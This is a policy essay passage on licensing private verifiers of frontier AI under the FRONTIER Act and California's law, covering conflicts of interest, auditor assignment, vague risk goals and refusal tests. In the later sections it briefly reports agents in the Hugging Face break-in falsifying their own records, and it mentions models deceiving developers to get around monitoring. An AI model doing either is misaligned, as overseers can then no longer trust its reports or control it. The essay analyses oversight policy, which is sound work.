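The most familiar objection to private verifiers comes from the financial crisis of 2008. Banks that created mortgage securities paid credit-rating agencies to rate them, and could switch to another agency if they disliked the rating. The official US inquiry into the crisis found that Moody's later downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. The agencies also had a kind of government approval, and financial rules steered many investors towards highly rated securities, so there was demand for ratings even when they were unreliable.

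SB 813's ban on fees that depend on the result does not solve this problem. A verifier can receive the same fee for a good report and a bad one, but still fear losing next year's contract over a bad one. Few companies are likely to be big enough to need a verifier under the FRONTIER Act, so a verifier could lose much of its income if one client left.

King expects competition among verifiers to help, because no developer will want one known to be slow or incompetent. But a thorough verifier may well be slow, and a developer might prefer one that finds fewer problems. Competition will improve safety only if the government can tell which verifiers are lenient and is willing to revoke their licences.

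A company can pay for an investigation of itself without corrupting the result. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI paid for the $400,000 worth of AI computing that METR, an evaluation organisation, used to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. METR still published findings that embarrassed OpenAI. However, this was a single investigation of an event that was already public. A verifier that depends on one client's contract for years would face more pressure.

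A better reply is to change who chooses the checker. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, the economists Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan assigned some auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited polluted less.

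The FRONTIER Act includes part of this remedy. It would let the Commerce Department order an extra assessment to check a verifier's findings, but the developer would still choose its verifier. Congress could instead charge developers a fee and let the department assign the verifiers.

### Whether anyone can verify the goal

A verifier also needs a clear standard to check against. The FRONTIER Act would require precautions good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a developer expects its model to produce $500 billion in benefits but thinks it has a 1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected loss is $100 billion, less than the expected benefit, so the model passes. But two honest verifiers could disagree about both figures by a factor of ten, and an optimistic developer could justify almost any risk.

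More precise goals also have problems. Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese standard for chatbots that requires developers to prepare at least 500 questions the model should refuse and at least 500 it should not. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the first group and no more than 5 percent of the second. Anyone with the questions can check this, but a model could pass and still help an attacker who rephrases a request 20 times. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to measure.

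Supporters reply that the law should set the goal and let verifiers improve their methods. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argued in a statement on the FRONTIER Act that "trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work", and that verifiers should be "accountable for real-world outcomes" (Fathom).

Comparing outcomes works well for common harms. A regulator can compare how many fraudulent payments two banks approve in a month, just as anyone can count the spam in two inboxes. Catastrophes are too rare for such comparisons. Suppose a careful verifier's client has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a careless verifier's client has a 1 in 100 chance. After five years, the careful verifier has a 99.5 percent chance of a clean record, and the careless one has a 95 percent chance. The government would learn very little from their records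 and might not find out which verifier was careless until a catastrophe happened.

Smaller incidents can provide earlier evidence. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report events such as losing control of a model, or discovering that it had deceived them to get around monitoring if the deception showed a much higher risk of catastrophe. Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight will begin too late unless companies also keep records as events happen and truly independent people verify them. Those records need protection from tampering by the AI as well as the company, since METR found that agents in the Hugging Face break-in had falsified some of their own records.

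### Protection before proof

It seems premature to take away victims' right to sue in exchange for certification if nobody can yet show that certification prevents harm. Ball would reply that a voluntary scheme has to offer developers something valuable, and that victims may benefit more from a developer that meets a higher standard than from a lawsuit they might lose. Both points are reasonable, but the second assumes that certification prevents harm.

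California's final law is a better starting point because courts can consider an audit without having to accept it. If certified developers turn out to have fewer incidents than others, legislators could strengthen the protection later. However, few developers may join in the meantime, which would make it harder to collect evidence about incidents. A compulsory scheme such as the FRONTIER Act avoids this problem because developers must take part.

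### Who writes the standards

Private verification could also let a closed group set the standards, as happened in the email industry. Hadfield and Clark object to leaving this work to industry bodies. They cite a 2021 report on bias in AI from the International Organization for Standardization, which treats discrimination largely as a matter of statistics. Elsewhere in the economy, judges, juries and regulators decide what counts as discrimination, and they ultimately answer to the public.

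In a regulatory market, elected governments would set the goals, but private firms would make many important decisions when they turned those goals into tests. A firm that competes on its methods also has a reason to keep them secret. California's law partly addresses this by requiring verifiers to send the legislature annual summaries of their methods. It also requires working groups on standards that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Under the law, the agency should consult consumer and labour groups "as appropriate", but it does not have to include them in the working groups.

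The FRONTIER Act would make developers publish their verifiers' reports but would allow redactions for reasons such as trade secrets and national security. State attorneys general who had signed up to receive the reports could ask the Commerce Department to review a redaction they thought went too far. Other people could not use freedom of information law to get the full reports from the department.

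Neither law gives people outside the industry a right to appeal a verifier's conclusion, even if a filter it approved keeps blocking their legitimate work or a model it approved puts them in danger. Under the FRONTIER Act, anyone could report a serious safety incident to the Commerce Department in confidence. The department would have to review reports from developers, but could choose whether to review those from the public.
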